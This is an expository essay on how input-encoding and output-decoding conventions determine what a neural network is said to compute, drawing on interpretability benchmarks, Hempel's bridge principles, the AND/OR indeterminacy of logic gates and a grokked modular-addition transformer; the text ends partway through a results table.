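# How encoding and decoding conventions fix what a neural network is said to compute

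## What has to be fixed before a network can be said to compute something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in stages, and outputs another list. Training sets the weights, and after that a given input always produces the same output. This description doesn't refer to sums, months or people's names, yet researchers regularly report that a network adds two-digit numbers or works out from a sentence who received the apple. Whether such a report is right depends partly on the arithmetic inside the network and partly on agreements about what the input and output numbers stand for. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds only for people who agree that a certain pattern of lit segments is a 7.

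A *bridge principle* is a statement of a convention that links quantities in the network to the terms of a task, such as numbers, truth values or names. A *reading* is a description of what the network computes, together with the bridge principles that make the description true. One network can have several readings, and moving from one to another (a *relabelling*) does not change any of the weights.

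### From tokens to scores

The transformer, the network design behind present-day language models, takes numbers rather than text as input. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A look-up table then turns each number into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still often study, each vector has 768 entries.

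The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Any number computed along the way is an *activation*. After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by one more table to get a *score*, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A higher score makes an entry a stronger candidate for the next token. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write the network as a chain of functions, each taking the activations of one layer to those of the next, with a last function that gives probabilities. Transformers and simpler networks differ only in which functions make up the chain.

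The usual way from scores to probabilities is the softmax formula. If the scores are z₁ to zₙ, the probability of output i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Only differences between scores matter here, since adding 10 to all of them changes nothing.

Turning probabilities into an answer requires a *decoding rule*, and the choice of rule can change the answer even in a tiny case. Suppose a network for yes-or-no questions has three possible outputs, the words "yes", "no" and "nope", and on some question their scores are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. The exponentials are about 7.39, 6.05 and 1.65, so the probabilities are about 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. Under the *highest-score rule*, which programmers call argmax, the answer is "yes". But "no" and "nope" mean the same thing, so someone who cares more about the answer than the wording has good reason to add their probabilities. The total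 is 0.51, which makes the answer "no".

The flip depends on two conventions. The *output-to-label mapping* counts "nope" as a "no", but this alone doesn't change the answer, because "yes" still has the largest single score. The answer changes only if the decoding rule also adds up the probabilities for each label before comparing them. Other decoding rules give other results. Sampling, which draws an output at random according to the probabilities, gives "yes" on about 49 runs in 100, so there is no longer a single answer. If the rule requires a probability of at least 0.6, there is no answer.

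Anyone who pools probabilities also has to state the temperature, because it can change the answer. The temperature is a constant that operators of language models often divide all the scores by before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, the pooled probability of "no" falls to 0.42, and the answer is "yes" again. Temperature doesn't affect the highest-score rule, since dividing by a positive constant never changes the order of the scores.

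### Encode, run, decode

A reading, then, has three steps. Encode an item of the task as input tokens, run the network, and decode the scores into an answer. The network computes a function f when

decode(network(encode(x))) = f(x) for every x in the stated domain.

For the sum of 13 and 25, encoding might write the text "13+25=" and convert it to token numbers. The network returns a score for each token, and decoding takes the top-scoring token and reads it as a numeral. If that numeral is 38, the equation holds for this item.

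Each part of the equation involves decisions, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) spells them out. It is a common test for methods that try to locate mechanisms inside language models. Its arithmetic task restricts the domain to operands of up to two digits and to subtractions with a positive result. It phrases each problem in six ways, some in words and some in symbols. The *token encoding*, the rule that says which token or tokens stand for which item, differs between models. Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small have a single token for an answer like 38, whereas Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B spell it digit by digit. For the digit-by-digit models, the team generated exactly as many tokens as the correct answer has digits and then checked for an exact match. This is a reasonable choice, but it means the decoding rule already uses the length of the correct answer.

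Requiring the equation to hold "for every x" is stricter than ordinary usage. Llama-3.1 8B got 96% of the additions and 88% of the subtractions right, so strictly it computes neither function on that domain. People who say it can add mean that the equation holds for most items. The alternative is to shrink the domain, as Mueller and colleagues did for their experiments on internal variables. They discarded every example the model had got wrong, so the equation holds by construction on the rest.

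Encoding matters as much as decoding. The benchmark includes simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, with the answer stated in the prompt. Qwen-2.5 0.5B answered all of them correctly when the options were labelled A to D, but only 52% when they were labelled with randomly chosen letters. The new letters changed the input tokens, so the network ran on different numbers, and this was not just a relabelling of the same computation. But the result shows that "the model can answer these questions" is a claim about the questions in a particular written form.

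The benchmark's other popular task, indirect object identification, is a cleaner case of one network under two conventions. The model sees a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues scored the same models on the same prompts in two ways. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary, while ranked-choice decoding picks the highest-scoring of the listed answers, which here are the two names.

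| Model and task | Greedy | Ranked-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2 2B, indirect object | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.30 |

So Llama scored the right name above the wrong one essentially every time, and in the 29% of cases that greedy decoding marked as failures, some token that was neither name had the top score. Llama can identify indirect objects if the experimenter supplies the two candidates, but when it has to produce the name without them, it succeeds about seven times in ten. The multiple-choice result is less impressive. That test had 50 questions with four options each, so the score rose from 3 right answers to 15, while random guessing among the options would get 12 or 13. Ranked-choice decoding restricts the answer to the listed options, and this restriction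 seems to account for nearly all of GPT-2 Small's improvement.

The equation itself has a weakness, because it places no limit on encode and decode. If a network returns its input unchanged and decode is a program that adds, the equation holds for addition even though the network has contributed nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of triviality. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount that early theories required only some mapping under which the changes in a physical system match the steps of a computation. After a series of triviality arguments, many people came to think this requirement was far too easy to meet. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, repeat an example from the recent literature in which the same record of changing voltage is Beethoven's Fifth under one labelling and a run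 of stock prices under another.

The usual remedy is to fix the encoding and decoding rules beforehand, apply them the same way to every item, and keep them too simple to solve the task themselves. There is no agreed measure of "too simple", and some cases, such as ranked-choice decoding, are borderline. But a rule such as "the token 38 stands for the number 38" is clearly simple enough.

### Where the term "bridge principle" comes from

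In a 1966 lecture, published in 1970, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel divided a scientific theory into two sets of sentences, which Lutz (2024), in *On Hempel on Hempel*, writes as T = ⟨I, B⟩. The internal principles, I, describe the theory's underlying entities and processes in new vocabulary. The bridge principles, B, connect that vocabulary to terms people already understood. *Theories in Science*, a set of university course notes on Hempel, gives the example of principles that relate electrons to voltage and current. On Hempel's account, a theory without bridge principles would explain nothing, and nobody could test it.

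A bridge principle can connect a theory to terms for things we can't observe directly. One of Hempel's examples was Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, which has to be connected to the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. We can't see wavelengths, but the term was already available from earlier physics.

Bridge principles are much the same as the older "correspondence rules", a term from the view of theories that Rudolf Carnap, Hans Reichenbach, Ernest Nagel and others had developed. Hempel presented his bridge principles as a departure from that view. Lutz argues that they were not, since Hempel had already treated correspondence rules as ordinary sentences of the theory in the 1950s.

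The analogy fits networks fairly well. A complete list of weights is like a set of internal principles, because with it anyone can predict every score exactly but cannot predict a single sum. The analogy is looser in one respect, since physicists discovered that moving electrons make up a current and could have been wrong about it, whereas the rule that "nope" counts as "no" looks like a decision. Philosophers have had a related argument about reducing one theory to another. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) says that most of them held that a reduction needs "bridge laws" as extra assumptions, independent of the reducing theory, but it denies that these laws have to be independent. The same question comes up inside a network, where a researcher may either stipulate that some activation stands for a carried 1 or try to show that it does from the part it plays.

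Interpretability researchers rarely use Hempel's phrase, but they do use bridge principles in the broad sense. Sutter and colleagues define an "abstraction map", which translates states of the network into states of an algorithm, and an "alignment map", which first re-describes the activations so that this translation is possible. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), an "alignment" gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a function for reading off its value.

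The encode-run-decode scheme has a history in work on what counts as a computer. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) wanted a test that would cover quantum and chemical devices as well as laptops. They start from physics, where scientists represent a physical system abstractly, such as an electron by a wave function, and check whether calculations with that description match what the system does. Computing reverses this process, because the user trusts the device and runs it to learn the result of the abstract calculation. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes the current form of the cycle, in which an abstract problem is instantiated in a device, the device evolves physically, and its final state is represented as the answer.

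The two routes have to agree only to within some tolerance ε, which limits how far off any answer may be. Language models are instead allowed a share of wrong answers. At 96% accuracy, 4% of the answers are wrong, and they may be wrong by any amount.

In this tradition the choice of representation is free. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020) notes that inverting all the zeros and ones in an ordinary computer's encoding simply gives another representation. However, Horsman and colleagues require a "computational entity" to do the representing, though it need not be human or even conscious. Without this condition, even a stone on the floor would count as computing, and if every physical process counts as computation, calling something a computation tells us nothing about it.

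Ma and Kanai, who write about theories of consciousness, dispute that encoding and decoding are part of computation. They give the example of a transistor. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, and engineers set the threshold between high and low, but once it is set, whether the voltage opens a gate depends on the device. They admit that they have not settled the dispute. It matters less than it might seem for deciding what a network computes, because both sides accept that the labels are conventional. They disagree about whether the labels belong to the computation or only to our description of it.

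### How current methods fix the two ends

Much recent work on the insides of networks uses *causal abstraction*, a family of methods that test by experiment whether a network's activations behave like the variables of a proposed algorithm. The definitions allow any reasonable mapping between the network's inputs and outputs and those of the algorithm. In practice, researchers stipulate these mappings and focus on the activations in between.

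Sutter and colleagues explicitly fix how inputs and outputs are mapped. They take their definition of abstraction from a 2019 paper by Beckers and Halpern, but add the restriction that the input map is the identity, so the algorithm receives exactly what the network receives, and that the output map is argmax. They add it because their networks and algorithms share the same inputs and outputs. As they point out, the network and algorithm must then give the same answers on the whole input set. This fixes the function before the analysis begins, so their main theorem, that under mild assumptions some alignment map will fit any such algorithm to the network, concerns only the steps between input and output. Mueller and colleagues also assume a shared input and output space, "to simplify".

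Pîslar and colleagues include an input map in their definition and note that earlier definitions had none. When no experiment is under way, their condition requires that translating the network's final state give the same result as translating the input and running the algorithm on it. This is nearly the encode-run-decode equation, except that their input map goes from the network's input to the algorithm's, while encoding goes from the algorithm's input to the network's. The two conditions agree if no two items of the task share an encoding.

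The output map need not be argmax, either. In a small worked example, Geiger and colleagues use a network that ends in a single number, and they take the logic circuit's output to be 1 when that number is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. They had to state this rule because no one could infer it from the network alone.

Researchers can reasonably stipulate how to read a network's inputs and outputs, since they have to hold something fixed to study the computation in between. In a model trained on human text, there is very good reason to read the token "38" as 38. The problem arises when researchers leave the stipulation out of their conclusions. "The model implements this algorithm" is short for "the model implements this algorithm if its answer is the top-scoring token", and the figures for Llama show that this condition can matter. Mueller and colleagues judge a mechanism by the difference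 in score between two answers, and say of this quantity that "the metric defines the task". Comparing Mary's score with John's tests a choice between Mary and John, which is a different test from asking for the next word.

### Function, algorithm and the meaning of an activation

With the ends in place, it becomes possible to keep apart three things that the phrase "what the network computes" runs together.

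What a network computes can mean its *function*, which is the answer it gives for each input. Given an encoding, a decoding rule and a domain, we can determine the function by running the network and looking at its answers, without examining its internals.

The *algorithm* is the series of steps that leads to the answer, and the function does not determine it. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, and asked in what order it added them. It might add X and Y first, Y and Z first, or all three at once. For 2, 3 and 4 the answer is 9 in every case, so the outputs don't reveal which algorithm the network uses. They note that any task has infinitely many algorithms, since one can always include useless steps.

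An *interchange intervention* can help show which intermediate sum part of a network holds when the network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The experimenter runs the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replaces the activations in that part with those from a run on 6, 1 and 9. If that part holds X + Y, the swap changes its value from 2 + 3 = 5 to 6 + 1 = 7, and the network should output 7 + 4 = 11. If it holds Y + Z, the swap changes its value from 3 + 4 = 7 to 1 + 9 = 10, and the output should be 2 + 10 = 12.

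Pîslar and colleagues could find the three numbers separately up to the fourth layer, but by the eleventh only the total remained. In the layers between, adding X and Y first predicted the results better than the other two pairings did, probably because a transformer can use X while it processes Y but cannot yet use Z. No pairing was fully accurate. The network seems to pass gradually from one state to the next, and the algorithms approximate that process.

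We also have to fix what a given activation stands for. Geiger and colleagues hold that this depends on the algorithm, because the algorithm divides the network into meaningful parts. Mueller and colleagues give an example of how easily an activation can be misinterpreted. They looked in Llama for the carried 1 of schoolbook addition. The sum 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so replacing the carry activations in the first sum with those from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. When they chose pairs of sums that differed only in the carry, the middle layers appeared to contain a carry variable. But in those pairs the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry. When they used random pairs, the effect collapsed, and they concluded that they had probably been looking at the tens digit.

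So the label "carry" implied predictions, and a wider set of interventions could provide evidence against it. The input and output labels are harder to test this way. Swapping the meanings of two outputs changes no activation or score, so any evidence for preferring one assignment has to come from outside the network, either from its training data or from how people use it.

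## One gate that computes both AND and OR

Relabelling is easiest to follow in a logic gate, an electronic component whose input and output wires each carry either a low or a high voltage. Engineers read the two voltages as truth values. An AND gate outputs "true" when both inputs are true, and an OR gate does so when at least one is. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a single gate, G, that can be either an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which voltage stands for "true". The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950.

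| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The first three columns list voltage ranges, which anyone can check with a voltmeter. The last two give the corresponding truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the high range stands for 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is AND. If the low range stands for 1, it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0, which is OR. Most people would call G an AND gate, but only because the higher voltage usually stands for 1.

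Fresco and colleagues call the physical list the gate's "grounding function" and any consistent way of replacing the voltages with symbols a "labelling". Nobody is free to choose the grounding function, because it is a hypothesis about the device. Measuring G could refute that hypothesis, but it could not refute either labelling.

The same thing happens in a single artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. It outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and 0 otherwise. The four possible sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 stands for true, the neuron computes AND.

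Now let 0 stand for true, and let y = 1 − x for each input, so that y is 1 when the input counts as true. The output counts as true when the neuron does not fire, which happens when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. Substituting gives (1 − y₁) + (1 − y₂) ≤ 1.5, or y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.5, which holds exactly when at least one input is true. So the neuron computes OR with the same weights and threshold. Someone who finds these weights in a trained network and reports an AND is assuming that 1 means true.

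Researchers have treated neural networks as logical systems since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 paper. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) survey the many ways of matching a network's states to logical statements. They warn that without some principle for choosing the match, every network represents all possible logical knowledge. The problem is milder for a single neuron, because swapping labels gives it a second reading but cannot produce every function.

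### What relabelling can and cannot do

A function of two true-or-false inputs gives an answer of 0 or 1 for each of four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. If we can swap the labels separately on each input and on the output, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible conventions for one device. Swapping an input's labels only reorders the rows of the truth table, while swapping the output's labels exchanges the 0s and 1s in the answer column. AND has a single 1 in that column, so every convention turns it into a function with either one 1 or three. There are eight such functions, and each convention gives a different one.

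XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one input is true. Its answer column has two 1s and two 0s before and after any swap, so no relabelling turns AND into XOR. By the same reasoning, the 16 functions fall into five classes.

| What the output depends on | Functions in the class |
|---|---|
| Whether one particular combination of inputs occurs | AND, OR, their negations NAND and NOR, "x₁ and not x₂", "x₂ and not x₁", "if x₁ then x₂", "if x₂ then x₁" |
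| Whether the inputs match | XOR and its negation XNOR |
| The first input only | x₁, not x₁ |
| The second input only | x₂, not x₂ |
| Nothing | Always 0, always 1 |

G's physical behavior determines the class. We can measure G's output for all four input combinations and find, without using any labels, that one combination gives one output voltage and the other three give the other. A convention then picks out one member of the class. Someone who says that G computes OR may just be using a different convention from ours, but no labelling of its two voltage ranges makes it an XOR gate.

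The number of classes depends on which relabellings we allow. If we may also swap the two input wires, the two classes of functions that depend on a single input merge, and four remain. Fresco and colleagues allow far fewer relabellings, because they use one rule for every wire, so that a high voltage means the same thing everywhere. AND can then become only OR, its dual, and XOR can become only XNOR. Self-dual functions do not change at all. For example, an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, computes NOT whichever voltage stands for true.

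Self-dual functions become rare as the number of inputs grows. For n inputs, they make up 1 in 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) of all functions, which is 1 in 4 for two inputs, 1 in 16 for three and 1 in 65,536 for five. Fresco and colleagues use this result to argue that the ambiguity is not limited to toy circuits. But these proportions are taken over all possible functions, and the ones that engineers build or networks learn are hardly a random sample. Fresco and colleagues also show that a circuit made entirely of self-dual parts computes a self-dual function, so even a large circuit can be free of the ambiguity.

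An inverter computes NOT whether high means true or false, as long as the same rule applies to its input and output. If high means true at the input and false at the output, the output always has the same truth value as the input. Using two rules would be strange for a gate that feeds other gates of the same kind. But a network that takes in a photograph and outputs a score has no common scale on which "high" could mean the same thing at both ends, so someone has to state a rule for each.

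Labels on wires inside a circuit are even less constrained. If we connect G's output to an inverter and let high mean true on every wire, the circuit is AND followed by NOT. If we then swap the labels on only the middle wire, it becomes NAND followed by a component that copies its input. The whole circuit computes NAND either way, so knowing the overall function does not help us label the middle wire.

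Reinterpreting inputs and outputs can also turn addition into multiplication. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir discuss a device that adds. Given 2 and 3, it outputs 5. If we take each number x to stand for 2 to the power x, the inputs are 4 and 8, the output is 32, and the device multiplies. A slide rule works the same way. The user adds two lengths, and because the scales are logarithmic, the combined length marks the product.

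### When physical states fall into different groups

Both readings of G use the same two voltage ranges and differ only in how they label them. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this "interpretative" indeterminacy. They distinguish it from "functional" indeterminacy, which concerns which physical states to count as the same. Their example of functional indeterminacy is a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and in the middle otherwise.

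| | Input 2: 0–3 V | Input 2: 4–6 V | Input 2: 7–10 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1: 0–3 V** | 0–3 V | 4–6 V | 7–10 V |
| **Input 1: 4–6 V** | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 7–10 V |
| **Input 1: 7–10 V** | 7–10 V | 7–10 V | 4–6 V |

To read this device as an ordinary logic gate, we have to merge two of the three levels. If low and middle both count as false, the output is true when exactly one input is true, and the gate computes XOR. If middle and high both count as true, the output is true unless both inputs are false, and the gate computes OR. XOR and OR belong to different classes, so swapping labels cannot turn one into the other. The class is therefore a fact about the device only once we have fixed how to group the levels.

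Some groupings don't work. Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention, as a theoretical possibility, grouping low with high and leaving middle on its own. Two high inputs give a middle output, while one high and one low input give a high output. Under this grouping, both pairs of inputs have the same labels but their outputs have different labels, so the device doesn't compute a function.

Fresco and colleagues discuss a simpler three-level gate, whose output is high only for two high inputs, low only for two low inputs, and in the middle for everything else. Grouping the middle level with high makes it an OR gate, and grouping it with low makes it an AND gate. They leave open whether this is a new kind of indeterminacy, understandably, since swapping the labels on an ordinary gate also turns OR into AND. The gate that can be XOR or OR is much stronger evidence of a new kind.

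A neuron with a graded output raises the same issue. If we remove the threshold from the earlier neuron, it outputs the sum x₁ + x₂, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Counting any output above 0.5 as true gives OR, counting only outputs above 1.5 as true gives AND, and counting 1 as true and both 0 and 2 as false gives XOR. The XOR rule is a little suspect, since the neuron only adds and the decoding rule does the rest. The AND and OR rules are suspect to a lesser degree, since they apply a threshold that used to be inside the neuron.

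The groups can also be finer or coarser. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe another device, which outputs the product of its two input voltages. Each input can be near zero, just under half a volt or just under one volt. Someone who reads the voltages as numbers will say the device multiplies, and someone who reads them as logarithmic codes may say it adds. Someone who only distinguishes voltages above half a volt from the rest will say it computes AND, or OR with the labels swapped. If any grouping were allowed, we would face the problem of triviality again, which Hilary Putnam and John Searle pressed.

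### What could make one reading the right one

Some philosophers think that what a gate's voltages represent determines whether it computes AND or OR. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, supports this view with a gate that controls an arm's movement. The gate's output is high when at least one input is high. In one set-up, high inputs represent pressure on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. We would then explain the arm's movement by saying that the gate computes OR. In another set-up, low voltages represent pressure. The output is low only when both inputs are low, so a low output represents pressure on both sides, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes AND. Since the gate is the same in both set-ups, Shagrir concludes that something outside it makes the difference. Mark Sprevak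 has similarly argued that to tell what a gate computes, we need to know at least whether 5 V represents 0 or 1.

On this view, G lying in a drawer presumably computes neither AND nor OR, although Shagrir would say that it *implements* both. The main difficulty is that, as Fresco and colleagues point out, the view presupposes a theory of representation, and the notion of representation is itself disputed. Pressure sensors make it fairly easy to say what a voltage represents, but it is much harder to say what a number deep inside a neural network represents.

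Shagrir replies, in effect, that we cannot do without content, because OR explains the movement in one set-up and AND explains it in the other. This is only partly convincing, since we could predict every movement of the arm from a wiring diagram with voltages on it, without mentioning truth values. But the diagram would not explain why the movement suits the situation, for example why the arm reacts only when it has a grip on both sides. The choice between AND and OR seems to matter for that explanation.

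Gualtiero Piccinini also looks outside the gate, but for causes rather than content. He holds that a computing mechanism has a job to do, and that its interactions with its immediate surroundings settle which of its possible structures counts as the computation. For the gate in the arm, those surroundings are the sensors that feed it and the movement it produces. Shagrir objects that if we treat the sensors, the gate and the arm's controls as one large device and swap the labels throughout, the whole device again has two readings. Some defenders of Piccinini's approach respond by appealing to the wider environment in which the system does its job. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, stress that people can use a conventional AND gate just as well for OR. They too think that context decides which one it computes, but they describe the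 role of the environment differently from Piccinini.

Locusts have a neuron that helps them escape from approaching objects, and Fresco and colleagues argue that we can describe one part of it either as adding or as multiplying by adding logarithms. The behaviour of that part doesn't determine which description applies, so researchers have to examine neighbouring structures to find out whether the incoming signals are logarithms. Fresco and colleagues cite work on the locust by Gabbiani and others as an example of such an investigation.

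Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that nothing inside a gate makes it AND or OR, but holds that the gate still has a definite computation, which is its pattern of voltage changes. Dewhurst compares a gate that outputs 5 V only when both inputs are at 5 V with its mirror image, which outputs 0 V only when both inputs are at 0 V. Either could serve as an AND gate in some system, but in the same circuit we can tell them apart without deciding what 5 V stands for. On this view, a three-level gate also has a definite computation, which is the full table of three levels. The two-valued readings come from our decision to merge some of those levels.

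A drawback of Dewhurst's view is that very few devices compute the same function. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one, which runs on water pressure, would compute different functions, as would two electrical gates working at 0–10 V and at 50–100 V. They also object that some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same function. Dewhurst can accept the second result, since it is more or less the point of the view, but the first objection is more serious. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, the argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, and is unsure of the best response. One option is to let the relevant experts decide which properties matter, so that voltage counts and temperature does not. Biologists do much the same when they treat two people's cardiovascular systems as equivalent despite many small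 differences.

Coelho Mollo's version avoids much of this trouble. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe it, this version also takes the finest table as the computation, but replaces the voltages with neutral letters, so that an electrical gate and a hydraulic one can have the same table. But without voltages, a gate and its mirror image also have the same table, because exchanging the letters turns one into the other. Dewhurst's way of telling them apart therefore no longer works.

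*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (2022) compares this with a problem about the imaginary numbers i and −i. We can exchange them throughout the algebra of complex numbers and everything still holds, so structure alone does not settle which is which. The paper discusses Doherty's argument that a computer's two digits might be just as impossible to tell apart. This seems right for an inverter, whose table stays the same when we exchange the digits. It is less clear for G, where one digit is the output in three rows and the other in only one. This difference distinguishes the two digits, but it does not settle which of them means "true".

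Another option is to accept that the answer is relative. According to Curtis-Trudel, a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and a system that implements several computations does so under different schemes. Shagrir suspects that this is not realist enough for someone like the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that computational structures are as real as written texts. A relative answer may be enough for claims about neural networks, because once someone has stated the labels, anyone can test whether the network computes the function.

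Fresco and colleagues do not regard indeterminacy as a problem. They speculate that brains exploit it by using one structure for several tasks. But they don't want scientists to stop at "it computes AND or OR". That description predicts the gate's behaviour correctly, but it is less informative than either answer alone, and a scientist who prefers one answer needs to give a reason.

### Names that cannot be wrong and groupings that can

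The status of labels came up again in a dispute about whether a computer could be conscious. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that no computation exists until an interpreter has divided continuous physics into symbols. Lerchner grants that a transistor can settle at 5 V without an interpreter, but treats grouping a range of physical states under the single symbol "1" as a separate step, called "alphabetization". For example, a rise from 2.0 V to 2.1 V is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because, according to Lerchner, an interpreter has declared the two voltages identical. This is partly an argument against Piccinini. Lerchner holds that even if a mechanism has stable states, we group them into a finite set of digits from outside.

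Ma and Kanai reply that this confuses naming states with grouping them. Unlike a grouping, a name cannot be wrong about the device, because renaming G's voltages changes none of our predictions about its output. If we draw the line between low and high at 0.5 V, instead of somewhere between 0.7 and 1.0 V, two inputs of 0.6 V count as high, so an AND gate should give a high output. But G's output could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 V, which may fall on either side of the line, so this grouping does not fit the way G responds.

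By their test, a property belongs to the system itself if it still holds under every renaming that leaves the system's behaviour unchanged. "Computes AND" fails this test, while "gives one output for one combination of inputs and the other output for the remaining three" passes.

Ma and Kanai consider an objection Lerchner could make, that deciding what to vary in an experiment already amounts to choosing a set of symbols. They answer that such decisions, unlike names, can lead to false predictions. They concede that a researcher has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to try. They claim only that, once the researcher has chosen sensibly, the system's behaviour determines the right level of detail. This seems enough to answer Lerchner about G, where the gap between the two voltage ranges leaves little room for a bad choice.

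The gate that can be XOR or OR is a harder case because both of its groupings always give correct predictions. One measure that Ma and Kanai suggest for choosing a level of detail is *effective information*, which is roughly how much we learn about the output by setting the inputs. If we set every combination of inputs equally often, the full three-level table scores 1.39 bits, XOR scores 1 bit and OR scores 0.81. The three-level description, which Dewhurst would also choose, therefore scores highest. AND also scores 0.81 bits, since exchanging the names of the two outputs does not change how often each occurs. For the same reason, no measure of this kind can help us choose between the two readings of G.

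## A transformer trained on modular addition

A small transformer is a richer case than a logic gate, because its tokens have far more possible labels and researchers have worked out its mechanism in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 is 7.

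The input is three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. The network returns 113 scores, one for each answer from 0 to 112. It has a single layer, with 512 neurons in the feed-forward step. The token for 57 is an entry in a table, with no digits and nothing to indicate that 57 comes after 56.

The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking", after the paper *Grokking* by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022).

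### Why the highest score falls at a + b

To a good approximation, the score for a candidate answer c is a sum of five waves:

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The numbers k are the network's *key frequencies*, and the weights αₖ are positive. To compute this sum, the network first uses its look-up table to place each number on five circles, one per frequency. On the circle for frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If k were 1, the numbers would go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before.

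The attention and feed-forward steps then add the two angles, using the formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. The last table compares this angle with the angle of each candidate c, using cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y. This gives one wave for each frequency, and the sum of the waves is the score for c.

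A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 113. The only c from 0 to 112 that satisfies this is a + b modulo 113. All five cosines equal 1 at that c and are below 1 at every other, so the highest-score rule picks the sum for any positive weights.

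By this argument a single frequency would be enough, but the margin would be tiny. With frequency 14 alone, an answer 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. On frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away from it, score only about 2.6.

### The evidence for this mechanism

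Nanda and colleagues found sizeable waves in the look-up table at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single frequency. The cosines and sines of a + b explain 93% to 98% of the variation in what the neurons pass on to the scores, and the five-wave formula explains 95% of the variation in the scores themselves.

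A good fit could still miss what matters for the answers, so the team also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that softmax assigns to the right answer. It would be 0 if the network always gave the right answer a probability of 1, and 4.73 if it spread its probability evenly over the 113 answers.

| Change | Loss |
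|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores with the five-wave formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each key frequency) that feed the scores | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
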